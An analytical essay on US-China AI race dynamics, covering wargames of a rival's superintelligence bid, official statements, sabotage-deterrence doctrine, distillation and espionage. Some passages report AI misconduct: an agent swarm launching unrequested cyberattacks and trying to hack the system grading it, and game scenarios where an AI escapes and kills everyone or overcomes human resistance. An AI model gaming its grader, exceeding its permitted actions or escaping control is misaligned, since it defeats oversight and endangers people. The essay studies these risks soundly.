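In tabletop exercises, officials and experts have practiced choosing between accepting a rival's decisive breakthrough and trying to stop it, a choice no real government has yet faced. A small group plays the leaders of governments or companies. The players receive a scenario and decide what to do, and a facilitator works out the consequences. Because the players don't risk lives by starting a war, we can't use an exercise to estimate how often real leaders would attack, but we can learn more about which beliefs make people want to attack, negotiate or wait.

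### How the runner-up responds in Intelligence Rising

The longest published record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game created by researchers from Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, a team divides its research effort among AI projects and takes up to two policy actions, openly or in secret. Teams invent their own actions, so they can steal a rival's research, attack the rival or offer it a treaty. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done. The facilitator decides the results using dice and scores for each team's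 budget and its military, cyber and soft power. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which is roughly AGI and would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

The facilitators describe how often players did various things, mostly in loose terms.

| What players did | How often |
|---|---|
| Stole model weights or research secrets | One of the most common actions |
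| Attacked the front-runner from second place | "Quite a few games" |
| Seized Taiwan's chip factories, when playing China | About a third of the most recent games |
| Used nuclear weapons | A few games |
| Agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly | A few games, usually with at least one side breaking the agreement |
| Delayed deployment because the AI might be unsafe | Never |

The intolerability premise predicts the attacks on the front-runner. Sometimes China and a Chinese company attacked an American project, and sometimes the American side attacked a Chinese one. But "attack" here includes actions a real government might take without much fear of war. In the facilitators' example, China and Tencent hack Alphabet to halt its research or steal it.

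It is also uncertain how often players resort to military action. The paper's summary says the loser of a race "often" does, whereas Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) says governments that fall behind "sometimes" do. The facilitators filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games, so these estimates are impressions more than counts.

Players representing China were more likely to use physical force when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety, so the threat of domination was not the only thing that provoked attacks. A China that feared an accident might have attacked even if it had trusted Washington not to abuse its power.

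Late in a game, one side often led in AI research while the other led in hacking, and a successful theft could narrow the research lead and transform the race in a single turn. Sometimes the two sides then negotiated or did nothing, but often the game became less stable. The facilitators consider such thefts among the most likely triggers of a conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race. In many games, several teams reached the most advanced technology on the last turn, so there was no monopoly for rivals to tolerate or resist.

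The games give less support to the idea that a threat of sabotage would keep anyone from racing. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait until it was safer. No team took it, even though many players worried about AI safety in real life. Teams could build up their hacking ability in secret, and their victims often discovered the danger too late. The games therefore mostly show teams sabotaging rivals without deterring them, and are not a fair test of whether a threat that everyone understands would deter racing.

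Attacks are probably more common in these games than they would be in reality because of how the games end. Fighting tended to break out in the closing minutes, when one side was about to win. A player who attacks on the last turn avoids retaliation, while a government that attacked could lose cities to it. The rules also make military and cyber power part of how a team wins, which encourages players to treat the race as a contest.

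While running the games, Gruetzemacher and his fellow facilitators became much more worried that a race would lead to direct military conflict. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that protected the autonomy of Western states, because they thought even defeat would be far better than a global catastrophe. They now consider such an agreement critical, since without one the losing side may see its rival's AI as a threat to its existence. They admit that nobody knows how to stop the winner from breaking it. The views of three researchers in Britain and the United States are weak evidence of what governments would accept, but they suggest that whether a monopoly is tolerable may depend on its terms.

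### Which beliefs made players more aggressive

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are closer to a real policy meeting. Players act as senior American officials, and a facilitator playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. Their staffs present courses of action, and the players recommend one to the president. RAND's Rich Girven reported 52 runs of nine scenarios within about a year. The two-hour runs took up more than 1,400 hours of players' time, which works out at about 13 players per run. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar group size for a scenario about an AI-designed virus, which 119 officials, analysts and other experts played in ten runs.

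The scenario most relevant to a monopoly is "Two Moonshots", which RAND ran six times. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes its two turns. In the first, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

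Many of the players' ideas were about speeding up American companies. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they discussed giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also considered actions that might help the United States stay ahead but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage took those actions more seriously. They wanted a more aggressive response, and wanted it so quickly that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures.

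Players' views about safety also affected their choices. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

The first of these patterns fits the intolerability premise, because players who expected a decisive advantage were more willing to take risks to keep China from gaining one. But a more aggressive response need not mean sabotage, since a government can also counter a rival's progress with export controls. All six groups also received the same scenario, so players either brought their beliefs about a first-mover advantage with them or formed them in discussion. Someone who already distrusts China may be more inclined both to expect a decisive advantage and to recommend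 tough action. RAND could test whether the belief itself changes the recommendation by telling randomly chosen groups that the advantage would last and telling the others that it would fade.

The players were also much less sure of the danger than the premise requires. They debated exactly how a Chinese AGI would harm American security, and they wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether the advantage would last. They had to decide whether to believe the Chinese timetable and the American company's claim. A real government would probably spend part of a crisis on the same questions while the rival's project continued.

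Fear of losing control of AI led players toward an agreement in Two Moonshots, but contributed to attacks in Intelligence Rising. The most likely explanation is that the players were in different positions. In Two Moonshots they represented a country whose own company might already have AGI, so they could offer to slow down if China held back. A Chinese government watching two American companies race has much less to offer.

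### When the weaker side has nothing to trade

Games from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, illustrate the problem of having nothing to trade. The group is best known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI that improves itself becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a game based on this scenario. About a dozen people played roles such as the American president, the president's chief of staff and the AI safety community. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. Each half-hour round represented a few months, and AI advanced at the scenario's pace whatever the players believed about it.

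Two other games from the project differed in which government was most afraid of AI. In one, an unusually competent and worried American president led an international agreement to pause AI development. China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits, because otherwise the United States would probably win the race. China tried to propose a different agreement, but even trading partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to support it.

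In the other game, the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and it was instructed to consider both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. It could not persuade the United States to pause because it had nothing to offer a country that was ahead and unafraid. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, so there was little time to catch up or build a coalition. Conventional missiles destroyed datacentres holding much of the world's computing power, but the AIs still won.

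The missile strikes do not confirm that China would find American dominance intolerable, because that was already written into the instructions. More surprisingly, one of the organisers thought China should have been bolder. Players who are told that a rival's monopoly is unacceptable may still hesitate or fail to see how to respond. These were single games, though, and other players might have started a war in the first round or found a bargain that these players missed.

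The premise also has to account for the first game, in which China accepted a deal for a share of what a stronger country was offering because it expected to do worse in a race. If real governments reason the same way, a state that is far behind may tolerate an American lead it would have fought to prevent when the two countries were close.

### Who the players were and what the rules assumed

Almost all these players were Western. Of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, 21 were held in Britain, seven in the United States, six in Belgium, Sweden or France, one in Singapore, and eight online. Players were usually more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones, though the facilitators were not sure that this comfort made their portrayals more accurate. Even Americans found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties. Players tended to portray the Chinese leadership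 as steady, predictable and serious about safety, but it would be rash to draw conclusions about the real leadership from this.

Few of the players were officials, either. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Half of the other 38 were for university courses, training courses or student groups. RAND has recruited more people with government experience. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands or France played cabinet ministers. But those sessions were about accidents and misuse, not a rival's bid for superintelligence.

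There are also too few comparable games to estimate how often any outcome would occur. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, criticises wargames described as analytic for relying on small numbers of runs, without enough control games or adequate allowance for bias. If players never chose sabotage in six runs of a scenario, the true rate among similar groups could still be nearly 40%. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has now run hundreds of simulations, which could narrow the range if enough of them used the same scenario and recorded every choice. More runs would not reduce the differences between the players and real decision-makers such as the Chinese Politburo.

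A game's rules can remove doubts that a real leader might have. A real leader might doubt that superintelligence is close, or that it would be decisive. Players of Intelligence Rising or the AI 2027 game have little reason to doubt that it is coming, because the rules produce it on schedule. The designers of Intelligence Rising deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, to show players that it might surprise them. Two Moonshots left more room for doubt, and its players did have doubts.

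TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an Intelligence Rising game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. It notes that the designers built their belief in imminent and dangerous AI into the rules. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. Nobody spent anything on safety research. In 2027 one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped and killed everyone. TIME mentions no attempt by the other teams to sabotage it. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, wanted the players to leave with a stronger sense of how quickly things could go wrong. That is a reasonable aim for a lesson, but it doesn't make the game a way to measure how often states would attack.

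In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, began a series of meetings in the White House Situation Room to prepare for AGI. Officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce attended, along with representatives of the director of national intelligence and the White House science office. In classified exercises, they tried to anticipate what the United States and China would do, and played the two countries' moves against each other under different conditions. These officials were the players best placed to show how a government would behave, but Sullivan has not said how the exercises ended.

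## Who says a monopoly would be unacceptable, and who would welcome one

Because the results of the White House exercises are secret, public statements are the main evidence of what powerful people think about a superintelligence monopoly. Influential Americans have mostly objected to a Chinese lead while hoping for a large American one. Chinese officials have complained about American control of AI technology, but have said little about whether superintelligence could decide a contest between great powers.

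### American dominance as official policy

In January 2025, during his first week back in office, President Trump signed an executive order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His administration's AI Action Plan, released in July, described a race for global dominance in AI and quoted Trump, who wanted "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" for the sake of national security.

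Read literally, this comes close to announcing a bid for monopoly. But most of the plan was about building datacentres faster, regulating companies less, and exporting American chips and models so that allies would rely on them. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's technical standards and benefit economically and militarily. The United States could achieve all of this even if China's AI were almost as good. The plan is therefore good evidence that Washington wanted to stay ahead, but weak evidence that it wanted a lead large enough to leave China defenceless. Chinese officials who read it may not have made that distinction.

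In 2026 Trump began to call all AI "super intelligence", so an American official who uses the phrase may mean chatbots. Trump's aim hardly changed. He has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Some commentators agree. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) praised Trump's instincts about winning the race.

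Mazarr observed in early 2026 that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. People who assume this have had little reason to decide whether they would fight to prevent a Chinese monopoly. Their statements are better evidence of what they want for the United States than of what they would refuse to accept from China.

### The case for a democratic monopoly

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for an American lead in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that automated research would produce superintelligence soon afterwards. He argued that a lead of only a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's much better technology was in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost very few soldiers.

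Aschenbrenner had two main reasons for wanting the United States to have that lead. One was that a dictator with superintelligence might never lose power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey, but AI surveillance and robotic police would remove that check. The other reason was safety. A two-year lead leaves time to slow down at the most dangerous stage and make sure the AI is under control, which a two-month lead does not. Aschenbrenner also proposed offering other countries, including undemocratic ones, a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence against them, in return for not building their own.

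Dario Amodei proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay he published that October. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and delaying its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually prefer this bargain to fighting a stronger opponent. He thought the result might be an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the position they held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

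Russia and China did not go to war over American dominance after 1991, probably in part because they could expect it to end. They could not expect that of permanent dominance. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both relied on generous terms to make up for its permanence, so their proposals depend on promises that nobody could enforce once the coalition was far enough ahead.

The moral argument does not depend on China's consent. Its supporters think parity with an authoritarian state would be bad in itself, because more than a billion people would live under a government that AI had made impossible to remove, and the two sides might still go to war. Elections, courts and a free press limit what a liberal government can do with its power. Anthropic argued on similar grounds in a May 2026 policy paper that democracies must lead in AI, and it singled out the Chinese Communist Party as the regime most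 able to use advanced AI to entrench authoritarian rule. Wildeford and Delaney, who doubt that deterrence by sabotage would work, add that accepting it would fix the existing balance of power and deprive the United States of a chance to make the world order more liberal and democratic.

Delaney compares racing with slowing down by multiplying the probability of solving alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) by the value of the world that would follow. Suppose this probability is 50% if the United States races ahead and 80% if threats of sabotage lead to a long joint slowdown. Racing is then better only if a future under American leadership is worth more than 1.6 times as much as one shared with China. If the threats also brought a 20% chance of a war that destroyed everything of value, the threshold would fall to 1.28. Someone who thinks a shared future would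 be only slightly worse should prefer the slowdown, while someone who expects it to contain a permanent tyranny might reasonably prefer to race.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of the argument more asserted than demonstrated. He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh everything else.

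The argument for a liberal monopoly also assumes that liberal institutions would survive it. Aschenbrenner feared robotic police because they would free a dictator from needing anyone's cooperation, and they could do the same for an elected president. American restraint during the atomic monopoly of 1945–49 offers some encouragement, but in those years the government still needed taxpayers, soldiers and scientists.

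### How Amodei's position changed

By September 2026 Amodei had become much more worried about the speed of AI progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow down how quickly they improve their models, though he did not want them to stop training new ones. One reason was that progress had accelerated drastically since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

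Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

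In November 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he still believed "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and that a general pause would be neither feasible nor desirable. He wanted Washington to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He also proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process that Hendrycks and Khoja want to make a red line.

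Amodei's objection to a Chinese monopoly has therefore stayed the same, but he has become less confident of a rapid American victory. This matches RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, where players who worried more about safety were more willing to seek an understanding with China. But Amodei still promises that careful pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, which will be hard to achieve if only the United States slows down. If it is eight months ahead and halves its pace while China continues as before, the lead will be gone in 16 months.

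An agreement that slowed both sides equally would preserve the United States' lead, so China would have reason to dislike it. If both countries halved their pace, the gap between their best models would stay the same, but China would need 16 months to close it instead of eight. A ceiling on AI capability would be better for China, because the United States would have to stop there while China caught up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need several laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Governments would have to decide whether "the same conditions" meant the same speed or the same ceiling.

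### What Chinese leaders expect from superintelligence

A Chinese government that expected superintelligence to be decisive would have good reason to fear an American monopoly. Wildeford and Delaney think such a government would probably conclude that China, or at least Communist Party rule, could not flourish under total American domination. China's leaders might therefore reject an offer that protected the country but not the party, even if accepting it would benefit many ordinary citizens.

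Mazarr doubts that they have reached this point. He wrote that most reports on official thinking agree that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. These experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI throughout the economy matters as much as having the best model. They also think that free, openly published models could win China lasting influence abroad, even if they are somewhat weaker.

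In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, gave a more anxious account in the journal of the country's internet regulator. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen wrote that some countries could now find many software flaws and carry out complex attacks automatically, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

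The official who runs China's main civilian intelligence service is alarmed about American AI. If a model can already threaten power grids, Chinese leaders don't need to believe in an intelligence explosion to fear a more capable successor. Subnuclear dominance, in which one state can cripple another without disarming it, would be enough to frighten them.

But Chen's worries went well beyond American power. He listed six dangers, starting with the threat to political security, since hostile people could use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply. The others included espionage, the use of algorithms in governing society, and the effect of AI on military operations. He also criticised export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and described AI as an international public good that should help poorer countries catch up. When Chen attacks monopoly, he is objecting to American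 companies and officials keeping technology from others. A government can address that complaint by developing its own chips and models, without destroying anyone else's.

Elsewhere in the article, Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and wants China to treat it as a strategic industry, mobilise national resources and become self-reliant (English translation by Cowhig, 2026, in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). Chen sees AI as extremely important to national power, but in the translated passages he presents it as an opportunity for China to seize and does not suggest that a rival is about to put victory beyond reach.

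Beijing also rejected American calls to slow AI development, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). This could mean that its leaders are calm about the race, since a government that expected to lose soon should welcome any delay. It could equally mean that they are worried and suspect the Americans of trying to lock in their lead.

Chinese state media have projected confidence. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they and other commentators claimed that the Trump administration wanted talks on AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, as Asia Times (2026) reported. They pointed to AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. They expected more American restrictions but thought these would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

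No senior Chinese official is known to have responded publicly to MAIM itself. This is a problem for the doctrine as a description of the present, because a Chinese threat that nobody has made can hardly deter an American president. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should try to make China more aware of the risks, which would be unnecessary if China already understood its position as Hendrycks and colleagues do. The silence does not show that China would do nothing, though, because a government planning to sabotage American projects covertly would have good reason not to discuss it.

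### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Official talks on AI between the United States and China lapsed after one meeting in May 2024, but Trump and Xi agreed to restart them when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), said the two leading AI powers needed to work together to develop the technology and improve its governance. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

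At their September summit in Washington, the US and Chinese leaders set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI (2026)* quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House says both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the quoted Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The accounts of their November meeting in Shenzhen differ more.

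| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange by November | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November |
| Incidents (September) | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control |
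| Wider rules (November) | Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI | Xi called for more coordination against safety risks |

Bessent described the military agreement in a television interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese report of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the agreement. Human control over weapons also does not ensure human control over AI research, since a country could keep a person in charge of every missile while its AI systems designed their successors unsupervised.

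Washington has also been careful to limit what the talks might lead to. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also reports that Kratsios rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Trump took the same position in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's language was more cooperative, but this need not reflect greater concern about safety, because a country that is behind has more to gain from restraining the country that is ahead.

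None of these announcements includes a limit on AI development, a red line or a warning that one country would interfere with the other's projects. An incident channel could still make sabotage less dangerous. If a Chinese training run failed unexpectedly, Beijing might suspect an American cyberattack, and a trusted channel would let Washington deny it before Beijing retaliated. At talks before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but Stan and Berkowitz both note that the White House has not explained what would count as an incident. A government that had just begun a secret recursion would be unlikely to report it.

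The two leaders' agreement may also be hard to carry out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that endorsement by leaders creates "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up on decisions. MAIM would need much of the same capacity, because each government would have to explain what it considered dangerous and recognise it in the other's laboratories.

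### Allies and smaller states

An ally of the United States might well accept an American monopoly, because it would probably not expect an American attack, might receive a share of the benefits, and would be unlikely to build superintelligence first. Japan, for example, would have much less to fear from an American superintelligence than from a Chinese one.

Even a close ally could worry about an American monopoly. Britain built its own atomic bomb because it did not want to depend entirely on the decisions of the United States, its closest ally. An ally would also suffer if American developers lost control of their AI, and its citizens could not vote out the American officials who allowed the risk. So an ally might accept American leadership and ask for a say in how fast the work proceeds, but be refused.

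Countries outside both camps have even less influence. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues, in response to Amodei, that coordination among democracies is only a beginning, because the dangers fall on everyone and those exposed to them should help write the rules. It proposes giving the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous AI systems to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond one coalition, with a role for the United Nations. The paper objects to rule by any small group, whichever country leads it, but most of the countries its proposal would protect could not stop a superpower.

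The 28 countries that formed AI partnerships with China did not agree to a Chinese monopoly by doing so. Many governments would take cheap, freely available models from China while buying chips from the United States, and may care more about access to AI than about who leads. Chen's appeal to the Global South suits these governments because it presents China as the country that shares its technology.

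Some allies could do serious harm to an American project. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwanese and South Korean companies manufacture most of the world's advanced processors and memory. Their governments could stop exports without hacking or bombing anything. An export ban would work slowly, because datacentres already built would keep running. Washington could also put enormous pressure on countries that rely on it for defence. A ban would work best if it began years before a recursion, when an ally would have the least reason to think the matter urgent.

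Britain, France and Israel also have skilled intelligence services that might be able to disrupt an American datacentre, but they would risk their most important security relationship because their involvement might be discovered. Most smaller states have neither valuable suppliers nor advanced hackers. A poor country might still hire criminals or recruit an insider, but it could not count on causing more than a brief delay and would have little protection if the United States retaliated.

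Deterrence may need only one state capable of sabotage, so allies who welcome the builder's lead may not remove the threat. They can still improve the builder's prospects by supplying chips, electricity, researchers and extra sites for datacentres, all of which make sabotage harder.

### What people say and what they believe

All of these speakers have reasons besides belief for saying what they do. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed to slow the race. A slowdown that kept everyone in their present positions would suit the company in front. Karpf grants that Amodei's fear may be genuine, but outsiders should give Amodei's essay less weight than they would if his proposal had gone against his interests.

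Officials also tailor what they say to their audience. Chen's article appeared in a Chinese regulator's journal, where he had reason, as a security minister, to show that his ministry is needed. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presented the same article to English-language readers as a call for the healthy and orderly development of AI. State media that tell the public China is winning would find it awkward to report that its leaders fear final defeat, even if those leaders do fear it.

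Alarmed public statements are weak evidence that a government would risk war over a rival's monopoly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we think there is an even chance that it would. Suppose also that a government willing to risk war would make such statements 60% of the time, and that a more tolerant one would make them 40% of the time, to win funding or sympathy. Hearing an alarmed statement should then raise our estimate only from 50% to 60%, and silence should lower it only to 40%.

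Statements are more informative when they go against the speaker's interests. An American official who said that the United States should never have a monopoly would be giving up something valuable, as would a Chinese official who admitted that China could not catch up. No leaders of either government are known to have said these things. Amodei's call for legal speed limits on his own industry comes closer to a statement against interest, although the limits would also bind his competitors.

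### If each side rejects only the other's monopoly

The statements of 2024 to 2026 fit the view that each side would most like to lead, would accept rough equality, and would hate to see the other far ahead. The US government has not rejected American dominance on principle, while China's government has publicly disavowed Chinese dominance. Deng Xiaoping told the United Nations in 1974 that China would never seek to be a superpower, and Chinese leaders have since repeated that it will never seek hegemony. But China has never had to keep this promise with a monopoly within reach, and American leaders are unlikely to rely on it.

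Deterrence by sabotage can work between governments that disagree about whether a monopoly would be acceptable. The United States can be deterred if it believes that China would wreck an attempt at supremacy and that the attempt would then not be worth making, even if it sees nothing wrong with American supremacy. The superpowers did not share a moral outlook during the Cold War either, and each was still afraid to attack the other.

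But deterrence then depends entirely on the threat. In the earlier example, the builder valued parity at 1 and its own monopoly at 2, so only the prospect of a heavy loss could deter it. A builder that valued its own monopoly at 0.9, because it thought nobody should have such power, would not want to race even if sabotage were impossible. It might still race if it expected its rival to, but a reliable promise from the rival would stop it. A government that wants a monopoly will keep looking for ways around the threat, such as hiding its research, dispersing its datacentres or waiting until its rival is distracted.

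One-sided objections also make misjudgement more likely. American leaders who are sure that their dominance would be benign may doubt that China would risk a war to prevent it and dismiss its threats as bluff. A country that objects to a monopoly only when a rival seeks it would also be much more inclined to retaliate if it were attacked.

Most outside governments with any influence would probably support their own side or stay out of the dispute. If they shared a moral objection to monopoly, American allies would instead help restrain an American project, and China's partners a Chinese one. The builder would have fewer saboteurs to fear than the claim about "every capable rival" suggests, and perhaps only one.

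The fear of losing control is the only objection both sides have raised that also applies to their own projects. The day after Chen's article appeared, China's internet regulator issued voluntary guidance that named loss of control as a core risk. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement in the United States for much the same reason, and Xi has called for AI to remain under human control. A joint limit on recursive self-improvement would not require either side to condemn its own ambitions. But Washington would have to accept the kind of international rule Trump has rejected, and Beijing the kind of slowdown it has dismissed.

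## What states have done to rivals' AI projects so far

The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* says MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. If so, those states should have gone beyond spying and tried to slow a leading AI project, or at least one builder should have held back for fear of sabotage. By December 2026 there had been plenty of copying, several countries had attacked datacentres, and the United States had spent four years restricting China's supply of chips. Very little of this looks like an effort to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence.

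### Spying and copying

Between May 2022 and April 2023 Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of its confidential files. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. Ding told investors he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology. In an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, he wrote that he wanted to bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, the first conviction on AI-related espionage charges, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

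The evidence at trial showed that Ding meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. Prosecutors did not have to show that a Chinese agency had recruited him, and he was founding his own company at the time. A saboteur could also use such files, because they explain what a training cluster depends on to run, but all of Ding's known plans were to copy the technology.

American agencies have described copying on a much larger scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other companies of training their models on answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies allege that the companies sent millions of requests, often through resellers that hid the requests' origin, and that Moonshot used a large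 amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They think the Chinese government probably knew about the copying, which is a weaker charge than having ordered it.

The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek first released R1 more than six months before OpenAI released GPT-5. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

Hendrycks and colleagues' diagram of the escalation ladder places the theft of model weights above ordinary espionage, alongside attacks that degrade a training run. Distillation is milder because it imitates a model's behaviour without taking the weights. It also gives the copier a reason to want American research to continue, the same interest Mueller described. Large-scale distillation is therefore better evidence that China is trying to keep up than that it wants that research to stop.

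### Covert sabotage

No government is known to have publicly blamed another for ruining the training of a leading AI model. The closest to an accusation over chips came in July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

States have probably tampered with training data, though for purposes other than sabotaging AI projects. In a memorandum on data poisoning, the Israeli research institute INSS (2026) lists the Pravda network among its real-world cases. The network consists of pro-Russian websites that publish huge numbers of articles, apparently so that chatbots will repeat their content. Whoever runs such a campaign wants chatbots to work well and have many users.

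American officials have recommended something close to sabotage. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, to make the copied data less useful. A Chinese model trained on that data could perform disappointingly for reasons its developers cannot identify, the outcome the 2025 paper predicted for covert attacks on training. Unlike Stuxnet, however, this method harms only those who take the answers without permission.

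One operation linked to China aimed to obstruct American AI infrastructure. FDD (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, describes ChatGPT accounts that produced comments and images to turn Americans against new datacentres. OpenAI banned the accounts and believes a Chinese technology company working for provincial governments was behind them. Many Americans already worried about electricity prices and pollution, so the posts may have had little effect. They were also cheap to produce and carried almost no risk of retaliation, which makes them weak evidence of how much China would risk to slow American AI.

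### Who attacked datacentres in 2026

Physical attacks are near the top of the escalation ladder, and until 2026 states had targeted datacentres mainly by hacking and spying. In 2024, for example, Ukrainian hackers destroyed data at a Russian datacentre with military links, according to Asia Times' *What Iran’s Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026).

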